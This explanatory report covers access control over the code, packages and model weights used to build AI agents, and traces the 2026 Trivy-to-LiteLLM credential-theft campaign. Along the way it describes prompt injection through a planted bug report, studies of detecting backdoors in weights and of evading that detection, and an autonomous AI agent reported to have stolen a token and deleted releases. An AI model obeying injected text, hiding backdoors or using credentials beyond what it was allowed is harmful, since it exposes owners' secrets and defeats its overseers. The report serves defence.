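# Access control over the code, packages and model weights used to build AI agents

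## What an AI agent is built from and who can reach it

An AI agent is a program in which a trained model chooses the next action, such as editing a file or running a command, and ordinary software carries it out. Developers assemble agents from pieces that many people make: source code, third-party packages, the model itself, and add-ons that teach the agent tasks or give it tools. Access control is the set of rules and mechanisms that determine who may read, change or publish each piece. Its aims are to stop people from altering what goes into the agent without permission (integrity) and from copying private code or model files without permission (confidentiality).

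Security engineers call this arrangement a supply chain. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, define it as the software that produces, transforms, stores and serves a system's artefacts, from data collection to running in production. An artefact is any file that a build produces or consumes, such as a package or a model file. To gauge the supply chain's scale, they assembled a reference system from 48 open-source projects with documented production use. Those projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which pull in others for a total of 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. Indirect dependencies contribute nearly four lines of code for every line that an operator chose.

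### The parts of a small coding agent

Suppose a team of five writes a coding agent in Python. The agent reads a bug report, edits files, runs the tests and proposes a fix. The team keeps the agent's source code in a private repository on GitHub and downloads packages from PyPI, the public registry that stores and serves Python packages. The equivalent registry for JavaScript is npm. After each code change, a build pipeline tests the agent and packs it with everything it needs into a container image, a bundle that runs the same way on any suitable server. The pipeline's steps run on a machine called the runner.

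The team downloads open model weights from Hugging Face, a hub for model files. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has the file can run the model. The team trains these weights further on its own code and keeps the result private. The last components are two kinds of add-on, skills and tool servers. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that the agent loads to learn a task. A tool server, or MCP server, is a program that uses a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol, to offer the agent tools such as a database search.

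The table shows who normally holds each permission. Its role names come from GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations*, PyPI's *Roles and entities in an organization account* and Hugging Face's *Access control in organizations*.

| Part | Who can read it | Who can change it | Who can publish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source repository (private) | Members with the read role or higher | Members with the write role or higher | The same members, by creating a release |
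| Third-party packages | Anyone | Each package's own developers | The project's maintainers and owners on PyPI |
| Build pipeline | Members with the read role can view its runs | Members with the write role or higher | The pipeline publishes other parts, with its own credentials |
| Container image | Whoever may download from the container registry | Whoever controls the build recipe, a base image or a package inside it | Usually the pipeline |
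| Model weights | Anyone, for the public original; organisation members, for the private version | Members with the write role, and anyone who can write to the underlying storage | The same members, by uploading |
| Skills | Anyone with access to the folder's host | Whoever can push to that folder | Anyone, from a host of their own |
| Tool servers | Anyone, if the package is public | The server's developers | Whoever controls the account or domain in the server's name |

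GitHub has five roles, and the step up to write matters most here because it gives a developer control over the build and release as well as the code. By default, a developer with the write role can push code, edit the workflow files that define the build pipeline, replace the pipeline's secrets and publish packages.

The build pipeline probably holds more credentials than any person on the team. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, build systems hold credentials for package registries, model registries, container registries and production servers, and a single pipeline may publish a package, export a model and build the container image. The image's contents are hard to trace afterwards. A team starts from somebody else's base image, which may itself be built on another, and installs packages from several registries on top, so no single file lists everything inside.

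Skills resemble packages, but they also contain written instructions that the agent follows. According to *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), a typical skill combines a central instruction file with installation scripts, helper code and dependency lists, and the model treats the instruction file as trusted context. Skills often come in larger bundles. Installing a plugin in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds the plugin's skills, tool servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments) to the user's machine. Anthropic's *Customize Claude Code with plugins* explains that anyone can build plugins and host a marketplace for them. Such a marketplace is a directory on a code host, which Anthropic recommends for groups that want ongoing updates from one catalogue. Anyone who can push to that directory can therefore affect what its subscribers receive next.

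Tool servers also influence the agent, because the tool names and natural-language descriptions they expose directly affect what it plans and which tool it picks (*MCP Pitfall Lab*, 2026). Editing one sentence of a description can change the agent's behavior without any change to the code. To publish a server in the Model Context Protocol project's official registry, which is still in preview, a developer must log in, and the project ties the server's name to a GitHub account or a web domain. The server's package is usually kept in a separate registry, such as npm, under a separate credential.

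Companies already keep inventories of ordinary software, known as software bills of materials. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes an agent version that adds model weights, fine-tuning data, system prompts and tool servers, since all of these shape what the agent does. *AgentFlow* (2026) also calls for recording which agent can invoke which tool and which tool can reach which resource. These relations are more useful for access control because they show how far an intruder could get from one bad component, while a list of parts only shows a team what to check.

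### Identity, permission and secrets

Every permission in the table depends on authentication, which establishes who is making a request, and on a separate authorisation decision about what that party may do. When a developer logs in to PyPI with a password and a second factor, PyPI authenticates the account. When the developer then uploads a release, PyPI authorises the upload by checking that the account has the maintainer or owner role for that project. An attacker can defeat authentication by impersonating someone else, or authorisation by finding an account with more rights than it needs.

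Programs cannot type a password and confirm the login on a phone, so they usually present a token, a secret string that stands in for a login. The service treats whoever presents the token as its rightful holder. The term "secret" also covers passwords and private keys. A long-lived token works until someone revokes it, so it can remain valid after the reason for issuing it has gone. GitHub warns of the same problem with deploy keys, which give access to a single repository. Anyone who has the private key can still read from the repository, or write to it if the key allows, even after the organisation has removed that person.

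The damage from a stolen token depends on what the token could do. Least privilege, the rule that a person, program or agent gets only the access its task needs, limits that damage. On Hugging Face, for example, a member with the write role can change, rename or delete every repository in the organisation, while a contributor can change only the repositories they created. A thief who takes a contributor's token cannot alter the rest of the organisation's models, but may still be able to read and copy them, because the contributor role includes read access to all of them. Some systems make it difficult to grant narrow access. The Model Context Protocol documentation warns that an organisation's token in the MCP Registry can publish and overwrite any server under that organisation's name.

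Prompt injection is text in something an agent reads, such as a web page or a bug report, that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. It gets around access controls without stealing anything. Suppose a stranger files a bug report with a hidden request to send the contents of a configuration file to some address. The agent has permission to read both bug reports and the file, and may well have permission to use the network. Each check passes because access control examines who makes a request, not where the idea for it came from. Least privilege still helps, since an agent cannot leak a file it could never open.

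### Hashes and signatures

Permissions control who may change a file, and a cryptographic hash lets a team detect that a file has changed. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a fixed-length string, in this case 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that matches a given hash. A team that recorded a package's hash last month can therefore check whether today's download is the same file.

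A hash doesn't identify who made a file, so if an attacker replaces both a download and the hash printed next to it, the new file will pass the check. To prevent this, the publisher can create a digital signature by signing the file's hash with a private key that only the publisher holds. An attacker would need that key to forge the signature, which anyone can verify with the matching public key.

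Both methods only compare a file with what its source released. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, guidance that New Zealand's NCSC shares with cyber security agencies from seven other countries, stresses that such checks miss any modification made before publication. If an intruder gets into the build pipeline, the pipeline will sign the intruder's code with the genuine key. A team that rents its model through a provider's interface has no weights file to hash.

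### Why integrity and confidentiality need separate controls

If the team signs its private weights, the signature check will fail when someone has altered the stored file, and the team can refuse to load it. The check doesn't detect copying, so someone can steal the file unnoticed by it and have a working model with a valid signature.

Suppose instead that the team restricts read access, so that only its five members can download the weights and source code. This makes copying them harder, but it doesn't stop the build from fetching a poisoned package from PyPI, because an attacker can poison the package without reading any of the team's files.

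A good deal of supply chain work covers only integrity or only confidentiality. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), for example, explains at length how Google protects models against tampering and sets confidentiality aside in a footnote. It helps to check which aim a writer means by "secure supply chain". The two aims overlap in credentials, because a leaked token is a confidentiality failure that can lead to an integrity failure if the token can publish releases.

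### How AI differs from ordinary software

Most of the agent's parts are ordinary software, to which decades of practice apply, but the weights are different. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish symbolic artefacts, such as scripts and container images, whose behaviour people can work out by inspecting them, from trained artefacts, whose behaviour they cannot. A reviewer can read a suspicious change to a script line by line, but cannot tell what a change to the weights does by reading the millions or billions of numbers it alters.

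Recent experiments weaken this claim for small models. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, gave a language model a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed a model with 270 million parameters. Some of the fine-tuned versions contained a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret phrase in the prompt switches on. The reviewing model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored versions and wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean ones. It found none of 48 backdoors in LoRA adapters, which are small add-on matrices that leave the original weights unchanged.

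Bulut did not test an attacker who knows the method, but Khilar (2026) did in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. Khilar's method recovered part of the secret phrase in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. When Khilar trained backdoored models to suppress the statistic that the method measures, recovery fell to zero and the backdoor still worked perfectly. Earlier work that Khilar reviews found that weight analysis works less well on larger models. Cryptographers have also proved that, for some kinds of network, an attacker who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection. So a team that downloads a large model from a stranger cannot count on inspecting the weights to find a backdoor, and has to rely much more on knowing who could write to the file.

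An independent party can often check ordinary software by compiling the same source again and confirming that the output matches bit for bit. It cannot check a model by repeating the training, because small differences in the order of the hardware's arithmetic add up over millions of steps, and two runs of the same procedure end in different weights. A hash therefore identifies a model file but gives no evidence of how someone produced it.

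Training also offers more ways in than a normal build. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe training runs made up of ad hoc steps across several systems, with tools that let engineers add new data or code during a run. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, gives the example of an insider who alters a saved checkpoint, the snapshot from which an interrupted run resumes, and then forces a restart. It recommends restricting who can write to checkpoint storage, signing each checkpoint, and verifying it before the run continues.

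A model's ancestry is also harder to trace. A fine-tuned model can inherit flaws from both its base model and the new training data. Developers can also merge several models by averaging their weights, or train a small model to imitate a larger one, and flaws can pass to the new model in these cases too. With ordinary software, developers can list a compiled program's inputs and rerun the build, but a model's history is available only if someone recorded it during training. Cesarano and Monperrus draw the contrast differently, taking each ordinary software artefact to have a single parent. This overstates the difference, since a normal program also draws on many libraries.

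Model files in some formats, notably those based on Python's pickle module, can run code when a program loads them. Anyone with permission to publish a model in one of these formats can, in effect, run programs on the machines of everyone who opens it.

### Who the attackers are

Credential thieves look for tokens and keys because a working token lets them act as a trusted publisher without exploiting a software flaw. State groups have more money and patience, and may want the model weights. RAND, a US research institute, ranks defences for model weights in five levels, from SL1 against amateurs to SL5 against top-priority state operations. Insiders already have legitimate permissions, and the Coalition for Secure AI warns that a privileged employee with access to storage could modify a model and leave few traces. AI agents are the newest of these threats. An agent may use valid credentials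 for something nobody asked it to do, either because injected text misled it or because it pursued its task by means its operators never approved.

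## How a stolen token led to the poisoned LiteLLM releases of March 2026

On 24 March 2026 a criminal group known as TeamPCP published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python package that AI applications use to reach language models from many companies. LiteLLM's source code was clean, and PyPI worked as designed, since the uploader presented a valid publishing credential. The thefts that led to that credential began a month earlier with Trivy, a free program from Aqua Security that scans software for known vulnerabilities. On 27 March the group published malicious versions of a second Python package, from the telephone services company Telnyx.

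The table follows the credentials from project to project. The last column gives the control that, judging by the incident reports, would most likely have stopped the attackers at each step.

| Step | Credential used | What it allowed | How long it worked | Control that would have broken the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late February: theft from Trivy's project | A privileged GitHub token in Trivy's automation | Deleting releases and publishing an editor extension | Until Aqua replaced it in early March | Running strangers' code without access to secrets |
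| Early March: incomplete change of credentials | A token that Aqua had not yet revoked | Possibly copying the new secrets | A few days | Revoking all the old credentials at the same moment |
| 19 March: malicious Trivy releases | The release bot's account, aqua-bot | Redirecting old versions and publishing a new one | Nearly three weeks after the first change of credentials | A second person's approval for every release and every change to an old one |
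| 19 to 24 March: theft from pipelines that ran Trivy | The pipelines' own secrets | Whatever each secret opened | Until each owner revoked them | Fixing Trivy to a known commit or file hash |
| 24 March: malicious LiteLLM releases | A PyPI publishing credential | Uploading any file as a new LiteLLM version | No expiry; LiteLLM revoked it after the attack | Trusted publishing, which replaces the stored credential with a token valid for minutes |
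| 27 March: malicious Telnyx releases | A PyPI token | Uploading any file as a new Telnyx version | No expiry; it still worked on 27 March | Trusted publishing |

### From Trivy's token to its releases

Developers run Trivy inside their build pipelines, where it needs broad read access. The security company Trend Micro points out that a scanner can read environment variables, configuration files and the runner's memory, which is also where a pipeline keeps its secrets. Anyone who can publish a Trivy version can therefore get code into thousands of other projects' pipelines and use it to read their credentials.

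Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) reports that attackers exploited a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's GitHub automation in late February and stole a privileged access token. The cloud security company ARMO (2026) attributes the theft to an autonomous AI agent called hackerbot-claw and reports that the thief used the token to delete all 178 of Trivy's GitHub releases. GitGuardian (2026), which searches for leaked secrets, reports that the thief also published a malicious version of Trivy's code editor extension. The token had very broad rights for one that a workflow could expose to outsiders.

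Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but some of the old ones still worked. According to Mondoo (2026), which reproduces the public vulnerability record, the replacement took a few days and Aqua did not revoke all the old credentials at once, so an attacker with a working token could have copied the new secrets as soon as they were in place. Aqua confirms that some credentials remained valid, but the copying of the new secrets is conjecture.

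It is also unclear whether the February thief and TeamPCP were the same party. Aqua describes a single attacker who kept access throughout, while SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) treats hackerbot-claw and TeamPCP as separate and describes TeamPCP as using whatever access remained.

At 17:43 UTC on 19 March the attackers changed the version tags of trivy-action and setup-trivy, two add-ons that run and install Trivy in GitHub pipelines. A version tag is a label that a project can move to different code, so pipelines set to use an existing version received malicious code. The attackers also used the aqua-bot account to start Trivy's normal release process, which built and distributed a malicious version 0.69.4. On an infected runner, the malware collected secrets but still let the ordinary scan run, so developers saw the results they expected.

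Accounts differ on how many tags changed. Aqua's timeline gives 76 of the 77 in trivy-action and all seven in setup-trivy, as does the vulnerability record. A technical passage in the same Aqua report, based on outside researchers' work, gives 75 in trivy-action, and Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* gives 75 of 76. The difference hardly matters to users, because nearly all the tags were unsafe by every count.

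Aqua gives two possible explanations for why one tag was not poisoned. The first is that a GitHub feature that makes releases immutable protected it. The second is that the tag already pointed to the code the attackers were building on, so they left it alone. If the second is right, the tag's survival is no evidence that the feature works. Aqua also found GitHub's "Immutable" badge next to the poisoned tags and advises users to rely only on full commit hashes.

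Aqua removed the malicious files about three hours after the attack began and, according to SOCRadar's timeline, revoked the compromised token later that evening. On 22 March the attackers put two more malicious Trivy images on Docker Hub, a public registry for container images, and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public. This was the second time Aqua had failed to shut them out after believing it had contained the attack. Its commercial product seems to have been unaffected, because Aqua builds it outside GitHub, with separate credentials, and adopts new Trivy code only after a delay and a security review.

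### How the theft reached LiteLLM

BerriAI, the company behind LiteLLM, ran Trivy as a security check in its build pipeline. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, name three weaknesses in that pipeline. It used whichever version of Trivy was current instead of a fixed one. Every step shared one environment on CircleCI, a hosted build service. That environment held the credentials for publishing to PyPI and to container registries as static secrets. As a result, Trivy could read the credentials for publishing LiteLLM, although it only had to look for flaws. Boost counted more than 230 secrets within reach of the scanning job.

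How the poisoned Trivy reached LiteLLM is less certain. Boost found that the scanning job installed Trivy from Aqua's Linux package repository, and that every run it sampled between 19 and 24 March received the clean version, 0.69.3. LiteLLM did not use trivy-action, so the rewritten tags could not have affected it. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) lists Linux packages among the channels that carried the malicious build. Both findings can be true because the malicious version was available for only a few hours on 19 March and Boost did not examine every run. Boost thinks it more likely that a pipeline job or a developer's machine downloaded the poisoned program directly from GitHub or used a poisoned container image.

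The link to Trivy is probable, but nobody has publicly identified the machine where the theft took place. LiteLLM and PyPI both accept the link, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because a LiteLLM maintainer who first blamed Trivy in public cited outside research that Boost had contributed to. The uncertainty affects which control to choose, because moving the scanner to a separate job would have protected the publishing credential only if the theft happened in the pipeline. Trusted publishing would have left no long-lived PyPI credential to find in the pipeline or on a laptop.

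The incident reports largely agree on what happened next. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) concludes that the attacker bypassed the official pipeline and uploaded the packages directly to PyPI. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the uploads to a token exposed through Trivy. CloudSEK, a threat intelligence company, wrote instead that the poisoned build published the releases. The company later told the security news site The Hacker News (2026) that the accounts describe different stages of the same attack. A direct upload fits the evidence better, because Boost found no GitHub release tags that matched the two versions.

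The first malicious version, 1.82.7, ran its hidden code only when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway component. The second, 1.82.8, followed 13 minutes later and ran the code whenever Python started on the machine, even if nothing used LiteLLM. PyPI quarantined both the same day, after about 40 minutes according to LiteLLM and two and a half hours according to PyPI. LiteLLM's official container image was safe because its build used fixed package versions.

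The attackers also controlled the GitHub account of Krrish Dholakia, the chief executive. At 12:49 UTC they used it to close the public report that warned of the malware. A few minutes later, they took just over three minutes to make 70 of BerriAI's private repositories public. According to Boost, some held configurations that large customers used in production. The attackers could not have done any of this with a PyPI credential. Boost concludes that they had Dholakia's personal GitHub token, because they also defaced 182 of his personal repositories. That token may have come from the same theft, since the scanning job's secrets included a GitHub access token.

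### Why LiteLLM was a rich target

LiteLLM can run as a gateway, a server that takes requests in one format and passes them to whichever model provider the application specifies. Suppose the five-person team from the previous section lets its coding agent switch between rented models from four companies. With a gateway, the agent needs only one address and one key, while the machine running the gateway holds the keys for all four providers, usually along with a database password. A thief who breaks into that machine can take every key and run up bills on the team's accounts.

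Many teams had LiteLLM installed only because another package depended on it. SOCRadar lists the agent frameworks CrewAI and OpenHands, and MLflow, a tool for managing machine learning projects, among these packages. If one of them did not require a specific version of LiteLLM, an ordinary installation on 24 March could bring in the malicious release.

The malware looked for much more than model keys. OSV's *Two litellm versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026), an entry in an open vulnerability database, lists the following:

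- private keys for logging in to other machines
- credentials for Git repositories and container registries
- files of application settings, which often contain passwords
- tokens for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many servers
- database and directory service configuration
- command histories and cryptocurrency wallet keys

It also tried to obtain temporary access tokens from cloud providers and to read Amazon's managed store for secrets. Moving passwords out of files and into such a store does not by itself prevent their theft. If a program on the host has permission to fetch a secret, malware running with the same permissions can fetch it too.

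### From LiteLLM to Telnyx

The first of two malicious Telnyx releases, 4.87.1 and 4.87.2, appeared at 03:51 UTC on 27 March, and PyPI had quarantined both by 10:13 (Telnyx, 2026). The attackers again had a PyPI token and uploaded the files directly, bypassing the project's GitHub release process. A typing error kept the malware in 4.87.1 from running, according to the security advisory reproduced in Averlon's *GHSA-955r-262c-33jc* (2026).

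Sources disagree about how the attackers got the Telnyx token. PyPI's report attributes both the LiteLLM and the Telnyx releases to a token exposed through Trivy. Researchers at the security company Endor Labs think the LiteLLM malware most likely collected the Telnyx token, according to BeyondMachines (2026). If they are right, the attackers needed at most three days to use the poisoned LiteLLM release to poison Telnyx. In either case, the Telnyx token was long-lived and still valid when the attackers tried it.

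Both projects have since adopted trusted publishing, but it did not protect LiteLLM from a different kind of theft. LiteLLM (2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 its own pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers had stolen GitHub login tokens and used them to both submit and approve the malicious release. Each control in the table's last column would have blocked a step taken in March, but these controls offer much less protection against someone who can act as the project's own developers.

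### The TeamPCP campaign

TeamPCP also used the credentials from Trivy in attacks beyond LiteLLM and Telnyx. Datadog reports that on 20 March the group released a worm on npm that stole publishing tokens, found which packages each token could publish, and published infected versions of them. The worm infected 28 packages from one publisher and 16 from another. On 23 March the group compromised two GitHub add-ons and two editor extensions from Checkmarx, another security company. Checkmarx later confirmed that credentials from the Trivy attack had given the intruders access to its repositories.

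The journalist Brian Krebs calls the campaign the longest spree of software supply chain attacks so far. His article *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) reports that TeamPCP emerged in late 2025, planted malicious code in hundreds of open-source tools and extorted its victims. The group would infect a tool that developers use, steal their credentials, and use those to infect the tools they maintain. Each theft could therefore enable both extortion and access to the next project.

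The evidence that TeamPCP was responsible has grown since March. At first it came largely from the malware, which contained the group's name. Aqua noted that someone else could have inserted the name, though the code also resembled the group's earlier tools. In July the FBI attributed the Trivy, LiteLLM and Telnyx attacks to the group in its alert *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026). The FBI also linked the group to Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm and PyPI. According to LiteLLM, the worm's victims in May included the official Python package of the model developer Mistral AI.

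In August, Australian police arrested two men from Western Australia, aged 21 and 23. They face 14 charges between them (Otto, 2026, *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged*).

### How many organisations were exposed

In August 2026 CloudSEK published a searchable list of organisations whose secrets the attackers may have taken. Early coverage put the number at more than 2,100, and CloudSEK now gives more than 2,500. SOCRadar's analysis uses 2,188 records. The totals differ partly because some captured files can be matched to an owner with more confidence than others.

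CloudSEK identified the organisations from about 434,000 files rather than by survey. It obtained the files from confidential sources and judged them to be the attackers' stolen material and logs. It worked out whose systems each file came from using traces such as the name of the machine that ran the pipeline and the email domains of the developers who had changed the code. Two separate checks had to agree on the owner, and CloudSEK kept the lower of their confidence ratings. A high rating also required the organisation's own domain to appear, and a match based only on a repository name was rated medium at most.

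In SOCRadar's set, 56 per cent of the records have a high rating, 39 per cent a medium rating and 6 per cent a low rating. A high rating means that a stolen file probably came from the named organisation, but it is not evidence that anyone used the credentials. Outsiders cannot check how CloudSEK obtained the files, and the company would not tell The Hacker News whether any organisation had disputed its listing. SecurityWeek reported the 434,000 figure as a number of pipelines, but CloudSEK says the figure counts files and acts of theft, and one pipeline can account for many of these.

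Most of the 2,188 organisations were exposed through Trivy, although press coverage presented them as victims of LiteLLM. SOCRadar found that 2,085 of them, or 95 per cent, showed signs of theft before 24 March, when the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared. The earliest record dates from 18:05 UTC on 19 March, 22 minutes after the attackers rewrote Trivy's tags.

The data may also understate the damage from the malicious LiteLLM releases. CloudSEK identified owners mainly from traces that pipelines leave, so laptops and ordinary servers are probably under-represented. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions. The estimate suggests that a few thousand organisations had secrets the attackers could reach, most of them because they ran a security scanner.

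AI credentials made up a modest share of what the files contained. SOCRadar found login tokens from 1,001 organisations, private keys from 481 and Amazon cloud keys from 321, but OpenAI keys from only 157. The number of secrets listed for an organisation does not reliably indicate how much harm it suffered. One entry has 3,459 secrets from only six files, which could have come from a single program printing all its settings.

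The police figures cover the whole campaign, whereas CloudSEK's files cover five days in March. Otto reports more than 1,000 compromised organisations, and Underhill (2026), in *Two Arrested in Australia Over TeamPCP Supply Chain Attacks*, reports more than 500,000 stolen credentials.

Far fewer organisations have confirmed an intrusion. The recruiting company Mercor acknowledged that the malicious LiteLLM versions had affected it. CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cyber security service, concluded with high confidence that the Trivy attack led to the compromise of a European Commission cloud account and the theft of about 92 gigabytes of compressed data. SOCRadar saw a seller on Telegram offering more than 150 gigabytes of material from the campaign. SOCRadar also reports that the security company Sophos has confirmed at least one ransomware attack that used credentials TeamPCP had stolen.

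## Who may change source code and workflow files

In March 2026 TeamPCP uploaded its own files to PyPI without changing LiteLLM's source code. Someone who wants to change the source has to get the change onto the main branch, the version of the code from which a project normally builds its releases. GitHub lets projects restrict such changes in several ways, but most of these restrictions are off by default.

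### From a contributor's machine to the main branch

Suppose one of the team's five developers fixes a bug in the coding agent. She records the fix as a commit, pushes it to GitHub on a separate branch and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge that branch into main. In a public project, a stranger without write permission can do much the same from a fork, a personal copy of the repository. The table shows the controls between the developer and the main branch, based on GitHub's *About protected branches* and *Managing a branch protection rule*.

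| Gate | What it checks | Who can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Login | The account's password and second factor, key or token | Anyone with a stolen token or key |
| Write permission | Whether the account may push to the repository | Nobody directly, though outsiders can still propose changes |
| Branch protection | Whether the change comes through a pull request and keeps the branch's history | Administrators, unless the rule includes them, and accounts on the bypass list |
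| Required review | Approval by a set number of people with write permission | The same accounts, and anyone who can add code after the approval |
| Code owners | Approval by the person or team named for a sensitive file | The same accounts; a file without a named owner has no such check |
| Status checks | Whether the required tests report success (a skipped test also passes) | The same accounts, and anyone with write permission who reports a false result, unless the team accepts results from one named app only |

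Once a pull request has passed every gate, anyone with write permission can merge it.

By default, a new branch protection rule blocks only branch deletion and force pushes, which overwrite the branch's history. The team has to choose any other requirements. On GitHub's free plan, these rules work only in public repositories, so the team must pay for a plan to protect its private repository. The team should also extend the rule to administrators, because they are exempt by default and everyone in a team of five may well be one.

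If an approval stays valid after the author pushes more code, someone who has stolen the author's account can add a malicious change to a pull request that a colleague has already approved. A team can have GitHub cancel approvals whenever the proposed changes differ from the approved ones. It can also require approval of the latest version from someone other than the person who last pushed code. GitHub considers cancelling approvals safer against this kind of hijacking.

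The second person approving a change could also be a program. Houwing (2026), in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows*, recounts that build workflows could originally approve pull requests, and that their approval satisfied a rule requiring one. GitHub added a setting to prevent this in 2022, but still allowed such approvals by default to avoid breaking existing projects.

### Why workflow files need stricter rules

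A workflow file lists the events that start the build pipeline and the steps the runner then carries out. A malicious change to this file takes effect on the project's runner, with access to its secrets, whereas a malicious change to the agent's own code does harm only when somebody runs that code.

Even when the main branch is protected, someone who can push another branch can edit the workflow file on that branch, and the edited version may run before anyone reviews it. GitHub (2026) explained that without the workflow execution protections it introduced in June 2026, a workflow runs from the file in whichever commit triggered it, and every account with write permission can trigger workflows.

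The new control lets an administrator list the accounts and the kinds of event that may start workflows, and GitHub checks the list before each run. The team could let a contractor push code without letting him run the pipeline. The list is in the project's settings, so nobody can loosen it by editing a file in the repository.

Naming code owners for the workflow folder protects the version on the main branch. The list of owners is also a file in the repository, so it needs an owner too. A team can require a person's approval before a job can use its most valuable secrets, and PyPI recommends this step for publishing packages. GitHub now holds suspicious workflow runs until a repository owner approves them, according to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them*.

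Each run also receives a temporary token for the repository. Houwing explains that this token could originally read and write almost everything in the repository. GitHub made it read-only by default in February 2023, but only for new organisations and repositories, so many older projects may still give it the broader access.

### How an outsider's proposal can run with the project's rights

Projects that accept proposals from strangers usually want to test them automatically, which means running strangers' code. GitHub's ordinary trigger for these tests, pull_request, uses the proposal's own workflow file, which the stranger may have edited. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that runs started from a fork therefore get a read-only token and none of the project's other secrets.

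These limits also prevent useful automation, such as adding a label to a stranger's pull request. In 2020 GitHub added the pull_request_target trigger, which takes the workflow file from the project's own default branch and gives the run access to secrets and a write token. This is safe as long as the workflow only reads the pull request. Some workflows also download the pull request's code and build or test it, perhaps because the tests need the password for a private registry. The stranger's code then runs with the project's rights and, as with prompt injection, every permission check passes.

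In December 2024 an attacker opened a pull request with a malicious branch name against Ultralytics, a popular computer vision library. Houwing reports that a workflow inserted the name into a command, which gave the attacker control of the build and led to four malicious releases on PyPI. Treating the name strictly as data would have stopped the attack at that step. *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization* (Fiedler and Larson, 2026) cites investigations that trace both this attack and the Trivy compromise to the pull_request_target trigger.

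GitHub has since restricted the `pull_request_target` trigger. *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) announced that from December 2025 the workflow file would always come from the default branch, so that an outsider cannot use a weaker file on an old branch. In June 2026, GitHub released a version of checkout, the add-on that workflows normally use to download code, that blocks code from forks in these privileged runs. GitHub (2026) notes that workflows can still fetch the code by other means or start from another event, such as a comment on an issue.

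A broader measure is to block the `pull_request_target` trigger by default in public repositories. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) postponed the block by a month, to December 2. Projects can opt out, and the block does not apply to private repositories. Fiedler and Larson, who work on security for the Python Software Foundation, have already removed dangerous triggers from the foundation's three GitHub organisations. They advise others to set a policy, check which runs it would block, and then enforce it.

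Only some uses of a risky trigger are exploitable. The Hacker News reported in June 2026 that a penetration-testing company scanned about 30,000 high-impact repositories and found more than 300 to be fully exploitable by anyone with a free GitHub account.

### Why a tag can move and a commit hash cannot

Workflows consist largely of actions, GitHub's name for add-ons that other projects publish. A workflow usually specifies the version of each action with a tag, which is a name that points to a commit. Someone with write permission to the action's repository can normally point the tag at a different commit. A commit hash always refers to the same code, because Git, the program that records the code's history, computes the hash from the commit's contents.

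Many tags move for harmless reasons. Maintainers of actions often move a tag such as v4 to the newest release in that series so that users receive fixes automatically. *Mutating the "Immutable"* (Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues, 2026) compared archived copies of public repositories from 2016 to 2025 and found 626,008 tag moves, 68 per cent of which changed the files behind the tag. Moves and deletions together affected only 0.41 per cent of the examined repositories with tags, but popular projects were more likely to be affected.

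The archive also recorded an attack on 14 March 2025, when 346 tags in a copy of tj-actions/changed-files, a widely used action, moved to a single malicious commit that exposed the secrets of pipelines running it. Of those tags, 340 had not changed for at least 148 days, so a tag could be unsafe even after months without changes.

Pinning means naming the full commit hash instead of the tag. A pinned workflow would have kept running the old code. *Securing Python projects from supply-chain attacks* (Schütze, 2026) notes that checking hashes even protects against a break-in at the hosting service.

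A hash does not show that the code was safe when the team chose it. The code may not even come from the action's maintainers, since a workflow can refer to a commit in a stranger's fork as if it belonged to the original project. Someone could propose an update containing such a hash, and a reviewer who sees only a long string of characters may accept it. Scientific Python, a community that publishes development guides, advises accepting only hashes that the team has verified or an update tool has produced.

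The pinned action may also call other actions by tag. *GitHub Actions の lockfile対応* (songmu, 2026) explains that pinning by hand does not stop these indirect dependencies from changing. GitHub made workflow lockfiles generally available in October 2026 (GitHub, 2026). They record the exact commit of every action a workflow uses, including the indirect ones, and administrators can require them.

The drawback of pinning is that fixes no longer arrive automatically. When GitHub planned to add the new checkout protection to older versions, it warned that users who had pinned their workflows to a hash would have to upgrade them themselves. A team that pins its actions therefore needs a routine for reviewing updates.

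### How many projects apply these controls

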